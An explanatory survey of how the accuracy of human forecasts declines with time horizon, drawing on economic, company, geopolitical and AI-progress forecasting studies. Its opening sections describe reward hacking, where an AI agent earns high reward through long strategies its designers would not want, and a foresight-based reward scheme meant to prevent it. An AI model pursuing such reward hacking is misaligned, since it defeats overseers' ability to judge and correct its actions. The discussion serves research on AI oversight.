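# How the accuracy of human foresight falls with time horizon and task complexity

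## What foresight is and how its accuracy is measured

Foresight is the ability to predict what will follow from an event, a plan or a single action. People rely on it when they must act before they know the outcome. A central bank sets interest rates using an inflation forecast, a doctor tells a family how many months a patient is likely to live, and a manager promises a delivery date. Economists, political scientists, physicians and software engineers have measured how accurate such predictions are. Accuracy is generally lower for more distant outcomes, but how quickly it falls varies greatly between subjects.

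The question now also matters for training AI systems. Suppose an AI system working on a large program decides to restructure the database, and a person supervising its training has to score that decision immediately. Whether the decision was good depends on how well the rest of the program works with the new structure dozens of steps later, so the score can be no better than the person's guess about those steps.

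### Rewarding an action before its result arrives

An AI system of this kind is an agent, which chooses an action, observes the response and chooses again. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, which rates the agent's behaviour with a number called the reward and makes highly rated behaviour more likely. An outcome reward rates the result of the whole attempt, such as whether the finished program passes its tests, while a step reward rates a single action. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two, outcome rewards are reliable as long as the final check is trustworthy, but they are sparse and don't directly show which steps helped. Step rewards do show this, but they often come from a learned model that can be biased.

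The sparseness matters more as tasks lengthen. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and observed throughout that a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. If an agent fails after 200 actions, a single score at the end does not show which of them caused the failure. Looking at what followed each action helps only partly, because the reward that follows an action also depends on later actions and on how the environment happens to respond (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *AdaStep*). For some work, the result is slow to arrive or hard to define. Newsroom America (2026), in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, gives the choice of a new research direction as an example.

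One way to avoid waiting for results is to base the reward on a prediction of them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed that an overseer (a person, or a system acting for one) judge how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent learns from that judgment and any immediate reward, never from later results. They call the judgment "non-myopic approval"; a plainer name is "foresight reward". The overseer may put great effort into it (they mention prediction markets and entire research projects as possible aids) but must not look at what the action led to.

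The restriction is meant to discourage reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. An agent that learns from outcomes can discover long strategies of this kind, and the overseer may not understand them well enough to object. Under foresight rewards, training gives the agent no incentive to prepare such a strategy over several steps. However, the agent may also miss good strategies that no overseer could have valued in advance. Farquhar and colleagues cite Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. How often overseers would make that sort of mistake, and how far ahead, depends on human foresight, which people have been measuring for decades without AI in mind.

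### Horizon, baseline and skill

The horizon of a prediction is the time, or the number of steps, between the prediction and the outcome. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human would need.) Complexity means the number of interacting parts in a system, together with its delays and feedback loops. Horizon and complexity can vary independently. Astronomers can predict the return of a comet decades ahead because few bodies affect its path, while a small change to a busy program can break something within a minute through a dependency nobody traced.

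Raw accuracy is a poor guide to foresight because some outcomes are easy to predict. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, notes in its guidance that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season will nearly always be right but has very little value. Forecasters therefore compare a prediction with a baseline, a simple rule that it must beat to be useful. Common baselines include the long-run average and "no change from today". Skill is the share by which a forecast reduces error compared with the baseline.

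For predictions of a quantity, such as growth or temperature, a standard measure of skill at horizon h is

R²(h) = 1 − (variance of forecast error at horizon h) / (variance of the outcome)

The baseline in this formula is the long-run average, since the errors of someone who always predicts the average vary exactly as much as the outcome does. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the average. But variance ignores a constant error, so a forecaster who is always exactly three points too high would still score 1. To estimate the measure from data, *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) uses squared errors, which do count a constant error. The result can then fall below zero, which means the forecasts were less accurate than always predicting the average.

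A simple series shows how skill runs out. Let each value keep a share a of the last deviation from the mean, and then add a fresh random shock. With a = 0.8 and a current value 10 above the mean, the best forecast is 8 above the mean for the next step, 6.4 for the step after that, and only 1.7 for eight steps ahead. The forecast error consists of the shocks that arrive in the meantime, each of them fading at the same rate as everything else in the series. If one shock has variance s², the error variance after h steps is s²(1 + a² + … + a^(2h−2)), or s²(1 − a^(2h))/(1 − a²). The variance of the outcome itself is s²/(1 − a²). Dividing one by the other and subtracting from 1 leaves

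R²(h) = a^(2h)

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, analyses the same kind of series for a = 0.3 and a = 0.95. Here they stand beside the case of 0.8:

| Steps ahead | R² if a = 0.3 | R² if a = 0.8 | R² if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.44 |

In the middle column, the typical error at eight steps is only about 1.4 percent smaller than the error from always forecasting the average, even though no better forecast exists. Diebold and Kilian argue more generally in *Measuring Predictability* that poor accuracy does not by itself show that the forecaster failed, since some series contain little information about their own future.

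The skill horizon is the longest horizon at which forecasts still beat the baseline. In the worked example, R² keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a definite skill horizon requires a cut-off. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, use 2, 5 and 10 percent. For a = 0.8, those cut-offs give skill horizons of eight, six and five steps, so the result varies considerably with the cut-off even when the series' behaviour is completely known.

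*The Forecast Skill Horizon* (2015), a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, put the skill horizon of weather forecasts at 16 to 23 days for conditions at a single place and moment, and considerably further out for averages over an area or a period. Meteorologists had earlier thought the limit was two weeks. Better models, better observations and the use of probabilities extended the limit, so a measured skill horizon depends on the forecasters' methods as well as on what they forecast.

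Choosing the baseline takes as much care as choosing the cut-off. Consumer prices rise in most years, so the average price level of the past half century is a very poor forecast of next year's level, and almost any guess close to today's level will look very accurate by comparison. For quantities that drift in this way, Breitung and Knüppel prefer to use "no change" as the baseline, or to apply their tests to the changes rather than the level.

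How accuracy changes with the time horizon also depends on what the forecaster knows. Catt describes a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern. A forecaster who knows only the current value can account for about a quarter of the variance one month ahead, almost none at six months, and more than 60 percent at twelve months, when the same season returns. Skill rises again at twelve months because this forecaster has so little information. A forecaster with the full history would already have last year's figure for every month, and when forecasts make full use of such a history, their error does not shrink as the horizon grows.

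### Scoring probabilities

Many predictions are about whether an event will happen. Their accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 90 percent scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, a useful reference point when reading a table of scores. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, summed the squared differences for both possible outcomes, so scores in his version, and in later work that uses it, are twice as large.

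Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. If the true chance of rain is 70 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while one who says 100 percent can expect a worse score of 0.30.

Brier illustrated the score with ten real rain forecasts, made for occasions on which rain fell three times. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30 percent every time, for a score of 0.21 in today's form. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095, an improvement, or skill, of roughly 55 percent, though ten cases are too few to judge the forecaster's ability. He also noted that nobody knows in advance that the rate will be 30 percent. With a guess of 20 percent from past records, the constant forecast would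 have scored 0.22.

A Brier score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: of all the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, shows how the score splits:

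Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The last term, uncertainty, depends only on how common the event is, and it is largest when the event happens half the time. In Kolassa's example, a forecaster makes 64 predictions and the event occurs 30 times. The forecasts are fairly well calibrated, but two of the eight cases rated at 0 percent happened and one of the eight rated at 100 percent did not. The score of 0.199 is, apart from rounding, the calibration error of 0.012 minus the resolution of 0.061 plus the uncertainty of 0.249. Perfect calibration would have improved the score by only 0.012, so nearly all the loss comes from the difficulty of the cases and from how weakly the forecasts separated them.

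A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and have no foresight. If it rains on 30 days in every hundred, someone who says "30 percent" each morning is perfectly calibrated, but has a Brier score of 0.21 and a resolution of zero, and cannot help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Likewise, giving all of an agent's actions the same score, even one that is right on average, would not help an overseer choose between them. An overseer who scored every action somewhat too high would do less harm, because they could still rank the actions correctly.

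### Sources of error, and why studies are hard to compare

Bias is error in a consistent direction. For example, people tend to underestimate how fast a small risk adds up, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues discuss in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. An independent 1 percent chance each year comes to 63 percent over a century. Noise is unsystematic scatter in judgments. Averaging the judgments of independent people reduces noise but does not remove a bias they all share. Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no forecaster could predict from the information available. A single accuracy figure combines all three, and separating them requires additional methods.

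Comparing figures between studies is harder still, because longer horizons usually come with harder questions. If a survey asks about next quarter's growth and about the fate of a government in ten years' time, any difference in accuracy could come from the subject as well as the horizon. Long-range questions can also be chosen to be easier, which distorts the comparison the other way. Tetlock and colleagues note that nobody could be expected to name the American president 25 years ahead, but that it was easy to see that Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons. They deliberately chose slow-changing subjects, such as national borders, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. Their results are therefore much more useful for judging whether any long-range skill exists than for judging how common it is. The best way to isolate the effect of the horizon is to ask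 the same question at several distances from the outcome.

A single variable can have several skill horizons, depending on how it is measured. Galbraith and Tkacz measured inflation both month by month and as a yearly rate updated each month. Two successive yearly figures share eleven of their twelve months, so the yearly series changes slowly and is easier to forecast. The WWRP/WGNE group also warns that pooling unlike cases can make skill look greater than it is. For example, a person who knows that deserts are dry and rainforests wet would score well on a worldwide set of rain forecasts without being able to forecast tomorrow's weather in either place.

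Most forecasting studies ask people to predict an event, but a foresight reward requires the overseer to predict what one action will cause. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the overseer's estimate of how much the action improved future prospects. A doctor may correctly predict that a patient will recover without knowing whether the drug made any difference. To judge the drug, the doctor would need to know how that patient would have fared without it, which nobody ever observes. The natural baseline also changes, from "things will go as they usually do" to "this action will make no difference", and a forecaster can beat the first for years without ever beating the second.

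## How soon economic and company forecasts stop beating an average

Economic forecasts are convenient for measuring foresight because professionals repeatedly predict the same few quantities at many horizons, and statistical offices later publish the outcomes. The firm Consensus Economics has polled more than 600 forecasters every month since October 1989. Averaging cancels out much of the noise in individual forecasts, and the firm's average forecast for each country has a reputation for accuracy.

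### The last quarter with any skill

Breitung and Knüppel took these averages for seven large economies and the euro area, from the middle of 1996 to the start of 2016. The forecasts ran from the current quarter to six quarters ahead. For each country and variable, they tested whether the forecasts beat the long-run average, starting with the current quarter and moving one quarter further out each time the forecasts passed. The skill horizon is the last horizon that passed.

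They checked in two ways. The error test compares the mean squared error of the forecasts with the variance of the outcomes. The correlation test fits the line

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast + error

and looks at whether β₁ is clearly above zero. A constant error counts against a forecaster in the error test but not in the correlation test, where β₀ absorbs it. Where the correlation test gives a much longer horizon, the forecasts may well contain information that a bias is hiding.

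Economists usually compare two sets of forecasts with a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. Breitung and Knüppel needed two new tests because the usual one works badly when one set is just the average, since a forecaster with no better information will also predict something close to the average. In simulations with 50 forecasts and weak but real skill one step ahead, the usual test detected the skill 12 percent of the time, their error test 71 percent and the correlation test 61 percent. The error test also gave more false positives, about 12 percent compared with 4 percent.

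The table gives the skill horizons in quarters, first by the error test and then by the correlation test. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total output of an economy. A zero means that only the forecast for the current quarter passed the test, and "none" means that even that forecast failed.

| | GDP growth over the quarter | Inflation over the year | Consumer spending growth over the quarter | Change in 3-month interest rate |
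|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Euro area | 2 / 2 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 3 | – |
| Japan | 1 / 1 | 3 / 4 | none / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Germany | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 / 3 | 2 / 3 | none / 3 | 2 / 6 or more |
| Italy | 1 / 5 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Canada | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| France | 2 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Median | 1.5 / 2 | 3 / 3 | 0.5 / 3 | 2 / 2 |

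In the version they published in 2021, Breitung and Knüppel conclude that the forecasts are "barely informative" beyond two to four quarters. The word "barely" is appropriate because tests on a sample this small can miss weak skill. By their rule of thumb, the number of forecasts multiplied by R² (the share of variance explained) should be at least ten for a reliable result. With 79 quarters of data, R² would have to be at least about 0.13, so the tests could easily have missed the skill in forecasts that explained a tenth of the variance.

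Growth has a short skill horizon partly because its deviations from the mean fade quickly. Breitung and Knüppel estimate that 42% of the deviation in American GDP growth persists into the next quarter. Putting a = 0.42 into the formula R²(h) = a^(2h) gives 0.18 one quarter ahead, 0.03 two quarters ahead and less than 0.01 after that. Forecasters have much more information than the last growth figure, but their skill horizon for the United States was still only two quarters.

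Forecasts can beat an average further ahead when they cover a change that has already been announced. Governments usually give long notice of a rise in value-added tax, which pushes up prices on a known date and leads people to shop early. Breitung and Knüppel excluded the effects of large changes in this tax from their Japanese and British samples. When they included these effects, forecasts of Japanese inflation beat the average at all six quarterly horizons, as did forecasts of consumer spending in both countries.

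### Why yearly growth looks easier to predict

Beating an average for inflation up to three quarters ahead takes little foresight, because the yearly rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, and some of those have already happened. Suppose that price rises in each quarter were pure chance, so that nobody could forecast them. One quarter ahead, three of the four rates would already be known, and a person who added them up and assumed an average fourth quarter would explain 75 percent of the variance. That share would fall to 50 percent two quarters ahead, 25 percent three quarters ahead, and zero four quarters ahead. Anyone who knows the current quarter's prices should therefore be able to beat an average three quarters ahead by arithmetic alone, as Breitung and Knüppel point out, and most of the forecasts got no further.

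The same arithmetic explains much of the disagreement between studies of GDP. Breitung and Knüppel report that Galbraith and Tkacz put the limit at about one quarter for growth since the previous quarter, but about four quarters for growth since the same quarter a year earlier.

Growth from one calendar year to the next reflects even earlier quarters. It compares average output in the two years, so it depends on seven quarterly growth rates, starting with the second quarter of the earlier year, weighted in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. If quarterly growth were purely random, someone who knew only past growth could explain 2 percent of the variance in annual growth 18 months before the end of the target year, 11 percent at 15 months, 32 percent at 12 months and 68 percent at nine months.

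This is a useful yardstick for Isiklar and Lahiri, in *How far ahead can we forecast?*, who studied calendar-year growth in 18 developed countries between 1989 and 2004. Consensus Economics collects 24 monthly forecasts for each year, the first in January of the year before. For the first six months or so, the forecasts hardly moved. In most countries, those made 18 months before the end of the target year were no more accurate than those made at 24 months, and the later version of *How Far Ahead Can We Forecast?* concludes that forecasts have little value beyond 18 months. But 18 months is also about where a person with no foresight whatever about quarterly growth would start to show some skill. (Real forecasters have a slightly harder job, since GDP figures come out with a delay.)

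The forecasts improved fastest at a horizon of around 13 months, or 14 in the later version, when no GDP figures for the target year exist yet. Isiklar and Lahiri suggest that forecasters were learning from monthly data such as employment and industrial production, from leading indicators such as building permits, and from the first estimates of growth in the year just ending. If so, a large part of forecasting next year's growth is working out the current state of the economy.

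Countries differed widely. Isiklar and Lahiri's main baseline was "no change", a forecast that growth will be the same as last year. Forecasts made 24 months before the end of the target year beat it in only four countries (seven according to the paper's abstract): the United States, Canada, Germany and Denmark. Portuguese forecasts first beat it at eleven months, and Irish forecasts at ten. At 24 months, the typical error for both countries was more than 40 percent larger than the baseline's.

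That baseline is a little unfair at long horizons, as they acknowledge, because nobody knows two years ahead what growth in the intervening year will be. The forecasters mostly beat both growth two years earlier and a ten-year average at every horizon. Breitung and Knüppel's forecasters lost to an average within a few quarters, but the average in their error test comes from the test period itself, so it benefits from hindsight, like the 30 percent rain rate that Brier warned about. A ten-year average that a forecaster could have calculated beforehand is easier to beat.

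### From one quarter to several years

Some other parts of the economy are predictable for much longer. Galbraith and Tkacz tested statistical models on American and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004. In their working paper, inflation was predictable for at least 36 months in both countries. Models of the American government's budget balance, as a share of GDP, still had skill after 16 quarters, the longest horizon tested. Growth in industrial production, however, was predictable for only about one month. According to the abstract of the published article, some models had useful content "several years into the future" and others had almost none after one or two months or quarters.

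Most of the difference comes from how persistent each quantity is. A budget deficit usually takes years to close, so this year's deficit is a good guide to next year's, but a good month for factory output doesn't help much in predicting the month after.

The three-year horizon for inflation is much longer than the three quarters in the table above, and the choice of period probably explains much of the difference. Inflation was high in the 1970s and much lower by the 1990s. The average across those decades is a poor guide to any particular year, and a model can beat it just by tracking whether inflation is currently high or low. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that such a shift would exaggerate their horizons. Breitung and Knüppel's data begin in 1996, when inflation in the large economies had settled down and the average was harder to beat. The American forecasters in their data seem to have known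 this, since the inflation forecasts they made in 2016 levelled off at about 2.3 percent for the more distant quarters, almost exactly the average for the period.

Economists often forecast well past these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about eighty published studies and found forecasts of American GDP as far as 40 quarters ahead. The median study went to eight quarters. Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith (2003), in *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices*, condensed a large set of indicators into a few summary measures and used them to predict growth in output and investment. The added data improved accuracy at short horizons, but they found no evidence that it lengthened the maximum useful horizon.

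### Recessions a year ahead

An average can be hard to beat and still be useless when it matters most. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The Consensus Economics averages did as follows:

| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
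|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

In the first row, the forecasters were right about 1,150 of the 1,306 years. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right about 1,153.

That comparison is a bit harsh, because these are forecasts of growth, and an economist who sees a 30 percent chance of a recession will normally still forecast positive growth. Forecasters also lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases between April and October of the year before, though not nearly enough. An and colleagues found that forecasters were also slow to adjust to unusually strong years, with forecasts still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year itself. They take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information,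 and aren't merely afraid of predicting bad news.

Official forecasters did no better. In April of the year before each recession, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast six of the 153. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported a wider count that included countries as small as Nauru. Even by the spring of the year the slumps happened, the IMF had forecast fewer than a quarter of them.

There is little sign that forecasters can foresee recessions much further ahead than they used to. In an earlier count of 72 recessions, in the San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn*, the consensus forecast in April of the year before was for growth in 70 cases. An and colleagues split their sample at the Great Recession of 2008–09. In April of the year before, forecasters foresaw none of the 70 earlier recessions and five of the 83 later ones. By April of the recession year, the figures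 were 25 of 70 and 59 of 83. So forecasters got much better at recognising a recession that was close or already under way, but only slightly better at seeing one a year ahead.

More recently, economists made the opposite mistake. In one poll in late 2022, 85 percent of them predicted an American recession for 2023. A year later, as the columnist Tyler Cowen noted, the recession had not come, and inflation had fallen without the millions of job losses the head of the Federal Reserve had feared.

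### Company earnings and stock returns

A natural baseline for company forecasts is the random walk, in which each change is unpredictable, so the best forecast of next year's earnings is this year's. Bradshaw, Drake and colleagues (2012), in *A Re-examination of Analysts' Superiority over Time-Series Forecasts of Annual Earnings*, found that stock analysts generally beat this baseline over the coming year. At longer horizons, the random walk was more accurate. It was also more accurate for small or young companies, and when analysts predicted a fall or a large change in earnings.

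For earnings two and three years ahead, extending the analysts' one-year forecast into the later years was more accurate than either the analysts' own forecasts for those years or forecasts based on last year's earnings. The analysts evidently knew something about the next twelve months that wasn't reflected in last year's earnings, but their adjustments for later years made their forecasts worse.

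A forecaster with little skill can still be useful by giving a realistic range of outcomes. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, tested whether senior finance executives do this. Over ten years they collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the return on the American stock market. Each executive gave a range that they thought was 80 percent likely to contain the actual return, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. Executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, and their ranges failed most often in those periods. Executives who were overconfident about the market also tended to be overconfident about their own companies.

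## Forecasts of political and technological events from months to decades ahead

Economists forecast the same quantities every quarter, but political events rarely repeat so regularly. A question such as whether a particular government will fall by June has only one outcome, so researchers have to pool forecasts about many different events to get a sizable sample. The clearest evidence on how accuracy changes with the time horizon comes from forecasting tournaments, where people can revise their probability for an event until the question closes.

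### The last year before an outcome

The Good Judgment Project was a tournament in which thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, an analysis covering three years, found that as information came in, forecasters' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. They were only about 3 percent overconfident. Unlike the finance executives who predicted stock returns, they seem to have had a fair idea of how little they knew early on.

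Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead, but some questions stayed open for more than a year. A chart in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) plots accuracy against the days left before a question closed. It measures accuracy by AUC, which reflects how reliably forecasters gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did about as well as guessing. "Superforecasters", a small group with outstanding records, did much better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Both groups were almost always right just before closing.

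The flat stretch between 375 and 125 days is hard to interpret. Only long-running questions have forecasts from a year before they closed, and those questions may have been easier than the rest. (These are human records. By November 2026, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions.)

### Why distant questions can look easier

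Metaculus and PredictionBook are websites where mostly hobbyists publish forecasts. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed nearly 50,000 readings of Metaculus's community forecast and about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, with horizons from one day to ten years. On any one question, later forecasts were generally more accurate. But when niplav pooled all the questions, horizon and Brier score were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook).

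Both results can be true because people ask different questions about the distant future. Suppose a site has only two questions. One is whether a close parliamentary vote will pass next month, and forecasters score 0.24 a month before the vote and 0.10 on the eve. The other is whether a stable country will leave the United Nations within five years, and they score 0.03 at the start and 0.01 on the last day. Accuracy improves over time on each question. But the three forecasts from the final month average about 0.12, compared with 0.03 for the five-year forecast, so pooling the questions would make people appear more accurate five years ahead than a month or less ahead.

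Niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than chance. The estimates ranged from less than a day to more than 10²¹ years, depending on the curve and how the forecasts were grouped, so these data can't give a usable estimate.

Older long-range forecasts are also hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, looked for records of forecasts at least ten years ahead and found that most lacked a probability, a baseline or even a clear meaning. One from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a study of several hundred old forecasts, but the scoring was also a problem. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study counted it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

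### Expert Political Judgment

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his Expert Political Judgment project. He asked specialists for probabilities on precisely worded questions about roughly 60 countries, such as whether the ruling party would keep its majority or whether defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. They answered questions about countries inside and outside their specialism.

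Tetlock's 2005 book compares short-term forecasts, of one or two years, with longer ones, mostly of three to five years. Experts' forecasts captured about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes in the short term and 13 percent in the longer term. For people forecasting outside their specialism, the figures were 14 and 13 percent. These percentages are converted from scores that Open Philanthropy quotes from the book. Expert accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", as Tetlock later wrote, but the decline was small and started from a low level. Tetlock and colleagues recall that even at short range, experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past rates when they predicted changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators.

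### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

A few of the project's questions covered much longer periods, and Tetlock and colleagues could score them only in 2022. Thirteen forecasters judged in 1988 which of 21 candidates (nearly all of them countries) would declare themselves nuclear powers and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another group of 34 answered the same question for a slightly different list and judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders and secession.

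Conditions were poor because forecasters spent only about a minute on each country and had to choose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points. As a result, 65 percent of their answers were zero. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other predicts the rate at which changes actually occurred, which benefits from hindsight.

| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
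|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that occurred | 2% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the experts' advantage came from resolution. For the 25-year period, experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9 percent to the others, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. When experts put a country above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. Expertise made no clear difference on borders, where experts scored 0.097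 and non-experts 0.092.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that each extra year of horizon worsened the Brier score by 0.002 on nuclear questions and 0.005 on border questions, or by 0.04 and 0.10 over 20 years. Part of this growth in error would occur whatever the forecasters did, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. Between those two horizons, the error of the actual-rate baseline grew by about 0.08 on both topics. Relative to this baseline, forecasters improved with horizon on nuclear questions, and at 25 years the experts' error was about half the baseline's. On border questions, both groups' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25.

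The nuclear result depends on three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Both relevant tests came within ten years of the forecasts made in 1997, and only North Korea's came more than ten years after those made in 1988. People therefore earned good 25-year scores mostly by foreseeing events within a decade and by recognising that the other countries would not test weapons. North Korea's test was the only change they could have foreseen more than ten years ahead, and only 13 people, four of them experts, had the chance to do so.

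Sceptics about long-range forecasting argue that small, untraceable differences soon change the course of history. They can say that Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving topics in a fairly calm period, that anyone who followed the news could rule out Sweden or Brazil, and that expertise didn't help on borders, which made up nearly half the questions. The researchers concede the point about the choice of topics.

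The optimists, called meliorists in the study, reply that the experts' advantage remains when only the three countries that tested weapons count as hard cases, and also when Iran is added. They can explain the border result by noting that building a bomb follows well-understood engineering, while nobody has an equally reliable theory of secession. This is plausible, but they would need to name in advance other subjects where experts should do well. For now, the study is decent evidence that some political outcomes are foreseeable ten years ahead, and much weaker evidence about the 15 years after that.

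A single event could also have erased the experts' lead. In 1997, proliferation experts put the risk of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while non-experts said 13 percent. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. Had one happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 for the 10- and 25-year forecasts, against 0.73 for the non-experts. With only one outcome to check, we can't tell whether the experts estimated the risk well or were lucky.

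### How risk adds up over longer periods

To extend a forecast from five years to 25, a forecaster has to work out how the risk accumulates. If an event has the same probability f in every period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it doesn't happen in any of T periods is (1 − f)^T. A 20 percent risk over each five-year period becomes 1 − 0.8² = 36 percent over ten years and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent over 25. Adding the five-year risks would give 40 and 100 percent, which is too high, and using the original 20 percent for the longer periods would be too low.

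Forecasters in the study raised their probabilities for longer periods, by an average of 4 percentage points from five years to ten and another 8 points from ten years to 25. Tetlock and colleagues applied the formula to each five-year answer and compared the results with the forecaster's answers for the longer periods. The average absolute difference was 8 points. Most forecasters whose five-year answer was 10 percent or more gave longer-range answers below the formula's, as if they had stayed too close to their first number. Proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

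Forecasters can be right to stay below the formula. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a serious weapons programme, and that such a programme would have a 40 percent chance of producing a test in each five-year period. The chance of a test is then 20 percent over five years, but only 32 percent over ten and 46 percent over 25, because each five years without a test makes it more likely that no programme exists.

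Tetlock and colleagues doubt that uneven risk explains the low answers for 1997 to 2022, but the border outcomes suggest that it might. Borders changed in 10 percent of cases within five years. At a constant rate, that would have grown to 41 percent within 25 years, but the actual figure was 23 percent, probably in part because a few borders carried most of the risk. The forecasters' average probability for the 25 years was only about 3 percentage points too low. The constant-rate formula did well on nuclear weapons, where one change in 42 cases within five years implies about 11 percent within 25 years, and the actual figure was 12 percent.

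### AI progress

Forecasting "no change" worked fairly well for borders and nuclear weapons, but it would have worked very badly for AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the AI results that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given them 24.6 percent. For the Olympiad alone, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

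The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did worse than two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend will continue". Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well.

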